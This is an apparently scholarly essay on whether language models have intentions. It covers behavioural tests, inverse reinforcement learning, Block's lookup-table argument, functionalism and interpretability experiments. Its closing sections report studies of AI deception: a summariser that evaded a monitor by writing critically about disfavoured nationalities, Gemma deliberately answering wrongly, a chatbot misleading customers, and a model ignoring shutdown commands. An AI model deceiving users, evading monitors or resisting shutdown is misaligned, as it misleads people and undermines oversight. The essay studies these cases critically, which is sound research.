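Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A trusting owner cannot tell which. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that is some evidence of a learned habit. An observer who considers only trusting owners may therefore attribute an intention to the dog when a wider range of cases would count against it.

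They also discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. An observer who sees only its conversations with Alice might think it was trying to mislead her. Suppose Alice says she will believe the opposite of whatever it tells her. A model that wanted to mislead her would now have a reason to give correct answers, whereas a model with a trained reflex would probably go on giving wrong ones.

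Requiring the pattern in every context would be too strict, since people who intend to take an umbrella sometimes forget it, but any weaker requirement needs a threshold. In the invented results for the ambulance test, the promise of help lowered the rate of urgent replies by 58 percentage points, which meets a threshold of 50 but not one of 70. The experimenter can list the contexts tested and say that the model "intends" an outcome only when the result is well above any sensible threshold. This leaves borderline cases undecided without casting doubt on the clear ones.

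### Many goals, one policy

An experimenter who had settled all these choices and knew what the model would do in every situation would still face a deeper problem, one familiar to engineers from *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method works backwards from behaviour to the rewards it seems designed to earn, and is useful when a skill is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

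Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observed policy π is optimal. A reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each situation, then fits the policy if

value of π under *R* ≥ value of π′ under *R*, for every other policy π′

Many reward functions can pass this test. In the standard levels of CoinRun, running to the right is optimal whether the reward is for the coin or for reaching the end, and it stays optimal if either reward is ten times as large. It is even optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, because every policy then does equally well.

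Ng and Russell therefore suggest rules for choosing among the candidate rewards. They prefer rewards that separate the observed policy as much as possible from worse policies, which excludes a reward of zero everywhere. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also favour rewards that are non-zero in only a few situations. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the behaviour does not show that they identify the agent's real goal.

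Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since a reward ten times as large expresses the same preferences. Further observation can remove more of it. For example, moving the coin can show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve the ambiguity mathematically for agents whose choices are random in a particular, known way, using observations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments. This requires knowing how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every method of this kind needs such an assumption, and work out how far the agent can depart from it before the inferred goal becomes wrong.

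### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when nobody knows how rational the agent is. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and bias. A pair fits the observed policy π if

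*p*(*R*) = π

Every reward function fits every policy if we choose the right planner, because we can always choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward.

A model that passes the ambulance test could be either of these:

| | Competent helper | Backwards saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user survives | The user dies |
| Planner | Chooses the reply that serves the goal best | Chooses the reply that serves the goal worst |
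| Reply when nobody has called for help | Urges the user to call | Urges the user to call |
| Reply when an ambulance is coming | Answers the question about aspirin | Answers the question about aspirin |

The saboteur's goal and planner are both the reverse of the helper's. The two reversals cancel out in every situation, so no test of behaviour can separate the saboteur from the helper. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would not separate them either, as the example of the mouse that ran away from the cheese showed. A third pair, with no goal and a planner that follows the rule "urge a call unless help is coming", also gives these replies.

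The helper seems the simplest explanation, and scientists often choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, *K*, by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then show that the pair with no goal is always close to the simplest:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy.
2. Add an instruction to run its planner on its reward function, which produces the policy.
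3. Add instructions to build a planner that follows this policy whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero.

The added instructions are short, so

*K*(pair with no goal) ≤ *K*(simplest fitting pair) + *c*

where *c* is a small constant. The saboteur is also about as simple as the helper, since its description needs little more than two minus signs.

They argue that a sensible explanation of people's behavior is probably much more complex than the pair with no goal, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's goals and biases would have to specify how strong the effect is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

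The argument is limited because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language, which nobody has precisely defined. They also say their argument that sensible explanations are complex is mostly qualitative. But the saboteur and the pair with no goal fit the behaviour in any programming language, and the proof applies to a language model as much as to a person.

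People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Dennett's procedure makes such an assumption in its first step, which is to treat the system as a rational agent. This excludes the saboteur, whose planner always does the worst thing for its goal.

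The assumption helps less in choosing between realistic explanations of an imperfect system. For example, it does not settle whether the models in Everitt and colleagues' experiment built their towers carelessly or also wanted short replies. An experimenter could tell a model that software will shorten its reply anyway, and see whether it then measures the blocks more often. If it does, brevity was probably an aim, though a determined sceptic could still say that the remark made a careless model more careful.

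Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition can be applied without deciding which goal a system has, and it assigns the helper and the saboteur the same intention because they behave in the same way. This makes the test easier to use, but it implies that the saboteur intends the user to survive, which is the outcome it least wants. The result should be called an "intention" only if the helper is the right description of the system.

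### The thermostat passes

The behavioural definition does exclude some systems. Kenton and colleagues mention a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, but a thermostat is harder to exclude.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a possible policy for a thermostat: turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. In a cold room, the thermostat turns on the heater, which warms the room. If the sun were certain to keep the room at 72°F, the thermostat would leave the heater off. Guaranteeing the warm room therefore changes the thermostat's behaviour, and guaranteeing any smaller set of outcomes would not. By the test that Ward and colleagues applied to GPT-4, the thermostat intends to warm the room. It also passes a control for side effects, because it would still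 turn on the heater if the electricity bill were certain to be the same either way.

If a policy is a rule that covers every input, the thermostat's policy has not changed, because it is following the same rule with a different temperature reading. In that sense, a trained language model never changes its policy either. However we define a policy, the thermostat and the language model should get the same treatment.

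Kenton and colleagues offer a stricter test. Suppose someone rewires the heater so it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so they do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because those systems would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them.

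Language models can do better on this test. If the user says the emergency number is out of order, a capable model will probably suggest another way of getting help, without retraining. A thermostat has no input that could signal that its heater now cools.

Ward and colleagues respond to the worry about simple systems by saying that their definition fits a system better the more rational the system is. This alone does not exclude the thermostat. If only the room's temperature can change, a thermostat always makes the best choice, which Everitt and colleagues' models did not do in tasks with blocks. The reply works only if rationality includes coping with many kinds of change, such as a reversed heater or an open window. By that standard, a language model ranks far above a thermostat, though someone still has to decide which changes to include. Intent then becomes a matter of degree, with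 thermostats near the bottom, as in Dennett's account.

### Three responses

Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes. Smith and colleagues, who take a similar view, give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. They may believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just on some flat surface, and perhaps nothing settles which. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a model aims at the user's safety or at their survival. Researchers can keep several candidates open. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), for example, describes a method that infers a language model's objectives with a measure of uncertainty.

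This response is reasonable when the rival descriptions agree about nearly everything the system would do. It doesn't justify leaving open whether the system aims for safety or for an approved answer, because those aims predict different replies in the remote village. There are also more rival descriptions for language models than for animals. Smith and colleagues note that we can assume an animal wants to feed, flee, fight and mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs.

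An experimenter could instead report each verdict with the choices behind it, saying that a model intended a call given a certain list of outcomes, a rule for grouping replies, a set of assurances and a threshold. Other people could then check the result, and if the experimenter made the choices in advance, nobody could suspect them of picking the ones that gave the answer they wanted. But two experimenters with different choices would no longer contradict each other, even if one said that the model intended the call and the other said that it did not. Anyone who has to act on the answer would still need a reason to prefer one set of choices. A verdict is more useful if it holds under every reasonable set, as it probably does for the model that rarely fetched the key once the locked door was gone.

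Evidence from training can narrow the candidates further. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human feedback and recovered rewards that approximated the training objectives, but it lists the ambiguity of rewards among the main difficulties. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce this ambiguity by focusing on pairs of replies that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

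But we can't infer the model's goal from the training objective alone. Training rewarded what the model wrote, and the helper and the saboteur write the same things, so both would have earned the same rewards. To conclude that the model is the helper, we have to assume that training tends to produce goals that resemble its objective. This is plausible, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an exception. Examining the network might show whether it compares the effects of possible replies at all, which a system that only follows a rule need not do. But if intent depends on what we find there, it does not consist only in how outputs vary with inputs.

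### Ordinary vagueness and real disagreement

Much of what input-output accounts leave undecided is also vague for people. Nobody can say exactly how regularly a person must act on an aim to count as having it, or whether someone who locks the door at night is aiming at safety or at security. For language models, it is similarly vague how regularly a model must act on an aim, which replies to group together as similar, and how finely to describe the aim. Choosing a reference set only requires saying which comparison we mean. A model's disbelief in its prompt causes experimental error, which better experiments can reduce.

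The difference between aiming at the user's safety and aiming at an approved answer matters much more, because it arises for almost every reply a chatbot gives. If models aim only at approved answers, they never intend anything beyond the conversation, which would be close to Frankish's view that they only play the chat game. Experiments can help determine which aim a model has, because the two sometimes call for different replies.

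Language models belong in the same class as thermostats if intent requires a system to cope with only a narrow range of changes, and closer to people if it requires a wide range. Experiments can measure how a model copes with each kind of change, but they cannot determine how many kinds intent requires.

The assumption of rationality also affects the classification, and more testing would not help. Without that assumption, a model that wants its user to survive would pass the same tests as a model that wants nothing.

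## Whether what happens inside the system matters

Two programs could give the same reply to every possible message and still work in different ways. On a pure input-output account, they have the same intentions, because intentions depend only on how outputs would vary with inputs. Functionalists disagree. They define each mental state by its *functional role*, meaning its causes and effects, including its effects on other states inside the system.

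### States that depend on other states

Functionalists bring in internal states because of an old problem with behaviourism. A behaviourist might define wanting an ice cream as a disposition to take one when offered. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) repeats Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's objection that a person who wants an ice cream will not take it if they think it is a tube of axle grease or would rather not owe anyone a favour. What a desire leads someone to do depends on their other mental states, so no list of inputs and outputs defines the desire by itself. The ambulance test has the same problem when a model disbelieves the news of an ambulance.

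Functionalists solve this by defining states together. In the simplest version, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a *machine table* gives the output and the next state for every combination of state and input. Here is one for an invented advice program:

| Message | If the program is in state 1 | If the program is in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I take aspirin?" | Urges a call, stays in state 1 | Answers the question, stays in state 2 |
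| "An ambulance is coming." | Says "good", moves to state 2 | Says "good", stays in state 2 |
| "The ambulance isn't coming after all." | Urges a call, stays in state 1 | Urges a call, moves to state 1 |

State 1 roughly amounts to assuming that help is still needed, but the table doesn't use those words. It identifies state 1 by what the program does in it and how it leads to state 2. Another program could give the same replies without having either state, by storing a separate answer for every possible conversation up to some length. An input-output account has to treat the two programs alike, while a functionalist can say that only the first has the states in the table.

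### A machine that looks up every reply

Block imagined a huge version of the program with stored answers. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and records those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

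This machine can reply sensibly to anything. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The argument carries over to intention:

1. If intentions consist in how outputs would vary with inputs, then two systems that would give the same outputs for all the same inputs have the same intentions.
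2. A lookup machine could give the same outputs as a person who has intentions, for all the same inputs.
3. The lookup machine has no intentions.
4. So intentions do not consist in how outputs would vary with inputs.

The machine would pass the ambulance test because its recordings include the conversation about chest pain both with and without an ambulance on its way, and with every control an experimenter might think of. By the behavioural definition of intention, it would be trying to get help to the user, even though it only matches text.

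Block admits he has not quite shown that the machine could match a real person. He adds that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

We can borrow Block's example of Jones to support the third premise. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. If one grandmaster gives up a bishop to draw out the enemy king, Jones makes the same move in the other game, but not for that reason. The argument doesn't depend on copying, however. Block says a lookup machine that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

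### How large the table would be

Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A more economical version of the machine stores only one reply to each remark, so only the user's sentences multiply the total. With 50 of them, it needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. With just three, it needs about 10⁴⁵, or one for roughly every 100,000 atoms in the Earth.

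People send chatbots messages longer than one sentence, which makes the table much larger. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, considers messages of up to 500 characters. Even if users mostly keep to the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented ones and a little punctuation, he estimates 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is an extremely small unit used in physics), so a table covering a single message and its reply would not fit in it. McDermott gives a total of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ for 50 exchanges, though his own figures multiply out to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

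One reply to Block is therefore that nobody will ever meet such a machine. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test for thinking machines. McDermott reports the defence that Turing claimed only that any machine that passes the test in the actual world thinks.

A defender of an input-output account could likewise claim only that every actual system with the right pattern of outputs has the intention. The ambulance test would then be good evidence of intent. But the defender would have given up the idea that intent consists in the pattern, because we would now trust the test because only a system with suitable internal workings could pass it.

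### Whether the table refutes interpretationism

Dennett replied to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference. According to Block, Dennett proposed that intelligence requires producing sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed. The lookup machine fails this condition. Block objects that people may fail it too, since their brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to get by. His main answer is that Dennett has conceded that internal processing matters, because the condition is about how the system produces its replies.

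That concession refutes a pure input-output account. It is less of a problem for interpretationism, because interpretationists can require that attributing intentions explain the behaviour better than any rival description. Anyone who knows how the lookup machine works can fully explain each reply by saying that it came next in a recorded conversation.

Block's case is a bigger problem for an interpretationist who adds no such requirement. By Dennett's test for real patterns, the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs and aims, because a description of her is far shorter than a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. So if the machine has no intentions, Block's case refutes the purest form of interpretationism too.

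McDermott doubts that we can be sure of this. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a whole mind. Programmers routinely speed up software by storing results instead of calculating them each time, and an automatic procedure could in principle do this for every result, turning the program into a table. Nobody would have written the replies in advance. McDermott argues that we should grant the table any mental states we would grant the original program. He thinks people dismiss the lookup machine too quickly because they consider only the simple program that searches the table.

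This shows that the intelligence in a table's replies need not be that of its programmers. But optimisation is only guaranteed to preserve outputs, not the way a program computes them. A program that looks up the stored sum of two numbers prints the same answer as one that adds them, but it does no addition.

A defender of the table could group all the positions in it where help has not been arranged and call them state 1, but that grouping would come mostly from the interpreter rather than the table. An engineer can change what the two-state program takes to be true about the ambulance by switching one state. To make the same change in the table, the engineer would have to find, among an astronomical number of positions, one that matches the present position in everything except the ambulance. The more strongly a functionalist requires distinct states that combine with one another, the more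 clearly the table fails that requirement.

### Why a trained network is not a table

Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights, far too few to store a reply to each of 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages. Most long messages are also an exact sequence of words that nobody has written before. A network can answer them only by reusing the same mechanisms for many different inputs.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what that machinery can contain. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. There are far too many possible games to memorise, but the model usually produced legal moves. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to judge, from the model's internal states, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The classifiers were wrong only 1.7 percent of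 the time.

A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so changing an internal state and observing the effect gives stronger evidence. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found active *features*, or patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable things, for Texas, and the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". A state that stands for Texas and combines with a request for a capital has the kind of role that functionalists care about. The researchers also found that the model used a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

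The network does contain small lookup tables. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one feature supplied the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, while other features estimated the rough size of the sum. The same feature helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, so this stored fact is a reusable part, unlike a recorded conversation. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation did not match the process they had found inside the model, which is one more reason not to treat GPT-4's own account as settling what it intended.

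These mechanisms differ from those in human brains, but Block does not think this matters in itself. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he calls it crude chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. On his argument, some ways of producing behaviour do not count as intelligent, but a system does not have to work as we do to be intelligent.

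But a pocket calculator isn't a lookup table either, so not being one does little to show that a language model has intentions. Another of Block's examples, closer to a language model, is a robot that contains a complete description of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would do. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, it calculates that you would say "Heraclitus" and gives that answer. Block suggests that it simulates your thoughts without thinking them, though he admits that he has not fully argued for this. If a chatbot works mainly by predicting what a helpful assistant would say, it may only simulate an assistant's intentions. A functionalist would ask whether the states used in the simulation affect one another as intentions do, which we can't answer without knowing what intentions do.

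### What an intention does

Michael Bratman gave an influential answer in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose someone torn between August in Rome and August at home decides on Rome. The intention then plays several roles that neither desire played:

- It settles deliberation. They stop weighing Rome against staying at home.
- It filters later options. They turn down a job in Oslo that starts in August, because they could not do both.
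- It prompts reasoning about means. They start working out how to get there and where to stay.
- It resists reconsideration. A small rise in fares does not reopen the question, though an earthquake in Rome would.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a logic for artificial agents on these ideas in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Its central notion is a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

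1. it has chosen to pursue *p*,
2. it believes that *p* is not yet true, and
3. it will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

To intend to do something is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of knowingly doing it. In a looser version of this definition, the agent may also drop the goal when the reason for it disappears. For example, someone who is going to Rome to see a friend may drop the goal of going there if the friend moves to Naples.

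The ambulance test checks whether the model stops once help is certain, but not whether it would persist otherwise, so it covers only part of the third condition. A model that urges a call in one message and would drop the subject in the next anyway could pass the test without any commitment.

Interpretationists can also accept Bratman's roles, as a richer pattern to look for in behaviour. They still disagree with functionalists about whether a system has intentions if it shows the whole pattern but has no internal states that play those roles.

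### One reply and a long task

GPT-4's reply about chest pain shows very little of this. GPT-4 may have settled a question about what to recommend, but the reply would read the same if the model had never considered anything else. No later option came up for an intention to rule out, and GPT-4 had no later chance to reconsider. The reply presents calling for help as a means to a safe outcome, but a stock phrase could do that too. This is not evidence that GPT-4 had no intention, because a person who grabs a falling cup intends to catch it even if they haven't deliberated or made a plan.

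These roles can appear over the course of a long task. Suppose a developer asks a model that can edit files and run tests to speed up a slow program. The model compares rewriting the program's search procedure with storing its results for reuse, and decides on the rewrite.

| Role | What an observer could look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Settling deliberation | The model stops comparing methods and begins the rewrite | The text so far favours the rewrite, and likely text continues in the same way |
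| Filtering options | It turns down a useful change that would conflict with the rewrite | It has learned a general caution about extra changes |
| Reasoning about means | It looks for files and tools that only the rewrite needs | It is reproducing a familiar sequence of steps |
| Resisting reconsideration | It keeps going when storing results becomes slightly more attractive, and stops if the rewrite proves impossible | It tends to continue whatever it is doing |

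An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by telling the model, halfway through the rewrite, that storing results would now save slightly more time. They would also give the same files and information to fresh copies of the model that have not made a decision. If most of the fresh copies choose to store results and most of the original runs continue the rewrite, the earlier decision is making a difference. It should make less difference when the advantage of switching is large.

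The decision might persist only in the model's written notes. The experimenter could test this by editing the notes to name the other method. If the model then follows the edited notes without comment, the decision was stored in the notes. This would not show that the model had no intention, since people also forget their plans and rely on diaries, but it would show that someone else could easily replace the intention.

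Written plans are also weak evidence if the model does not act on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote a note about measuring the blocks several times and then ignored it. It had reasoned about the means to its goal but showed no commitment to them.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can also look for these roles inside a network. In the same 2025 study, the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended with "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, rather than only when it reached the last word.

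The researchers then changed these features. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing a feature for words that rhyme with "it" made the model end the line with "jaguar". Suppressing only the "rabbit" feature made it end the line with "habit". The researchers also tested 25 poems by adding a feature for a new final word, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, and its second line originally ended with "night". When the researchers added "green", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

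The experiment gives the most support to the claim that the model reasons about means. The features for "rabbit" helped produce "like" earlier in the line, which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". The rhyme feature also acted as a filter, since the model ended the line with "jaguar" only without it. There is less evidence that the model had settled on a word, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break.

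The features might still be forecasts rather than intentions. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a member of the research team gives the example of a model answering "An astronomer" when asked who studies the stars. To predict "An" instead of "A", the model has to work out that the word after it will start with a vowel. Training on prediction therefore rewards looking ahead, and a model could look ahead without aiming at anything.

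In a system whose predictions become its outputs, a forecast and an intention are hard to tell apart. They should differ when the expected outcome becomes unlikely, because an agent would act to bring it about, while a forecaster would only revise the forecast. An experimenter could test this by inserting a few words in the middle of the line that make "rabbit" an unlikely ending. If the model still worked "rabbit" in at the end, that would suggest a commitment to the word. If it switched to another rhyme, it might be committed only to rhyming. If it gave up on the rhyme, the plan would look more like a forecast.

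The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the study also doesn't show that the model always plans. They say their method may have missed some of these features.

### Recognising its own words

Users can sometimes write part of a chatbot's reply for it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this to test whether Claude models can tell what they had been about to say. He showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, models usually said it was an accident.

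Next, Lindsey took the pattern of internal activity that represents the word and added it while the model processed the text before the answer. The model then responded more often that it had meant to give the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with trials in which he added no pattern or the pattern for an unrelated word. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence. Adding the right pattern only after the forced answer had no similar effect, so the model was not just responding to the idea of bread when he questioned it. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

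These results suggest that some models keep a record of what they were about to say and later compare their words with it. An agent that sticks to its plans needs something similar, because it has to notice when events depart from what it intended. This comparison also links internal states to one another, and input-output accounts leave out such links.

Lindsey's more modest explanation is that the model checks how likely the word was given its earlier predictions. The record would then be a stored forecast, as in the rhyme study. Even if the model had planned to say "bread", it was not saying it to bring anything about, so the experiment does not test for the kind of intent at issue in the ambulance case.

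It also shows how easily a model's report of its intentions can be wrong, since Lindsey had chosen the word himself. In a related test, he added the pattern for a concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20 percent of trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test on large open-source models. Those models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to make up common, concrete concepts. A model might therefore notice that a reply was not what it had intended to say, yet be unable to report what it had intended.

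In another experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The word's internal pattern was stronger when he told the model to think about it. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the pattern had faded by the last layer of the network, so it had practically no effect on the sentence. The model resembles Byrne's walker, who notices a rabbit and never shows it. The pattern isn't an intention, and the model may just have marked the word in its instructions as worth attending to. But the experiment shows that a network can hold something through a task without anyone being able to discover it from the text the network produces in that task.

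### An ambulance test from the inside

The methods used in the rhyme and "bread" experiments, which concern words, could also be applied to the ambulance test, which concerns an outcome in the world. A researcher would find the features that become active when a user says an ambulance is on its way, then add them while the model answers a user who hasn't mentioned one. If the model stopped urging the user to call for help and answered the question about aspirin, its advice would depend on an internal state that represents help as coming. The model would have no statement to doubt, because the prompt wouldn't mention an ambulance, but the features might carry other information as well.

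To find the aim itself, the researcher would need to identify an internal state that represents the user getting help, is active before the model starts its reply, and affects how the model recommends getting that help. Suppressing that state should weaken both the advice to call an ambulance in a city and the advice to get a lift from a neighbour in a remote village. If the model had instead learned a separate rule for each situation, suppressing whatever produces one piece of advice should leave the other unchanged.

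## What a finding of intent would imply

People who ask whether a language model intended something usually want to settle a further question, such as whether it lied, who is responsible for the harm it caused, or whether it has interests that deserve protection. The sense of intent they need depends on that question. A company predicting what its model will do next can use a much less demanding sense than a judge deciding whether someone deserves punishment.

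### Lying with and without intent

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident, although the dealer's records show a crash. The chatbot may have misread the records. It may have read them correctly but learned to answer "never" to all such questions because its developer rewarded it for sales. Or it may have answered "never" to make the customer believe it and buy the car. On the traditional definition of lying, the chatbot lied only if it was trying to mislead the customer.

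Researchers have handled the requirement of intent in different ways. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi et al., 2023) drops it and counts a false statement as a lie if the model demonstrably "knows" the truth, so a habit of answering "never" can be lying too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) calls a system manipulative if it acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly, which leaves open whether the intention is real. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) keeps the requirement and formalizes it, defining deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the system itself does not believe.

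The formal definition is useful because it suggests tests. Suppose a customer says she wants a crashed car to restore. A chatbot that denies accidents in order to sell cars should now admit the crash, while one that denies them out of habit will still deny it.

Smith and colleagues considered leaving intent out as a way around the problems of identifying deception. A model that sets out to deceive has to say things it believes are false, so a detector of known falsehoods could in principle catch every such lie, along with many statements that deceive nobody. But building such a detector still requires an account of belief. If developers train a model to give a wrong answer whenever it sees a certain phrase, the model may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a model that writes fiction is stating falsehoods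 at all.

For many harms, nobody needs to establish intent. Smith and colleagues give the example of chatbots that flatter vulnerable users and reinforce their delusions. A developer can measure flattery and train the model to do less of it without knowing whether the model intended it. Intent matters more when a model might work around the developer's measurements. A chatbot that denies a car's past accidents out of habit will also deny them to an inspector, who will notice, but one that is trying to sell cars might tell the inspector the truth and keep misleading customers.

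This question is about what the model would do in other circumstances, so an interpretationist or input-output account is enough to answer it. The developer has to know how the model behaves across a wide range of situations, but not whether its aim is "real" in any deeper sense.

### Telling deception from habit and role-play

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that biologists use for deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only under threat, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make her opponent believe, and would play differently if she thought the opponent would see through it. Smith and colleagues call only the poker player's behavior strategic deception.

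A single transcript rarely shows where a language model belongs on this scale. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a reflex for writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they say someone would have to investigate.

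Another case looks more like deliberate deception. The prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a claim that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would defeat the purpose of misleading the user. Smith and colleagues think that Gemma may have had competing tendencies to refuse and to follow the format instruction, though they allow that it might have wanted to deceive and been unable to suppress the explanation.

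Role-play raises a similar problem. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who had reason to hide a security breach from the President, it assured him that everything was secure. It also described its own ramrod posture and adrenaline, as a novelist would. The character deceives the President, but the model probably was not trying to deceive the person who wrote the prompt.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers too often skip such questions. It compares research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day act as an interpreter, but when he reviewed recordings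 of Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim begged repetitively for an orange.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, studies of scheming also rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no agreed theory of what would count as evidence, and use words like "pretend" and "willing" that the results do not support. In one study, experimenters told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did so. This shows that models can hide what they know, but they may just have been following instructions. Another study counted attempts by models to cheat at chess. Its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, because a model that made one intentionally might be trying to confuse its opponent. A bad move would then also count as cheating, so the researchers had to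 assume intent in order to collect the data that were supposed to reveal it.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing a menacing story with a harmless one that has the same structure. If a model sometimes ignores a shutdown command that conflicts with its task, researchers could tell it to recommend one dessert, also tell it that another is better, and see whether it wavers as often. If it does, that would suggest that the model handles conflicting instructions unreliably, not that it wants to survive.

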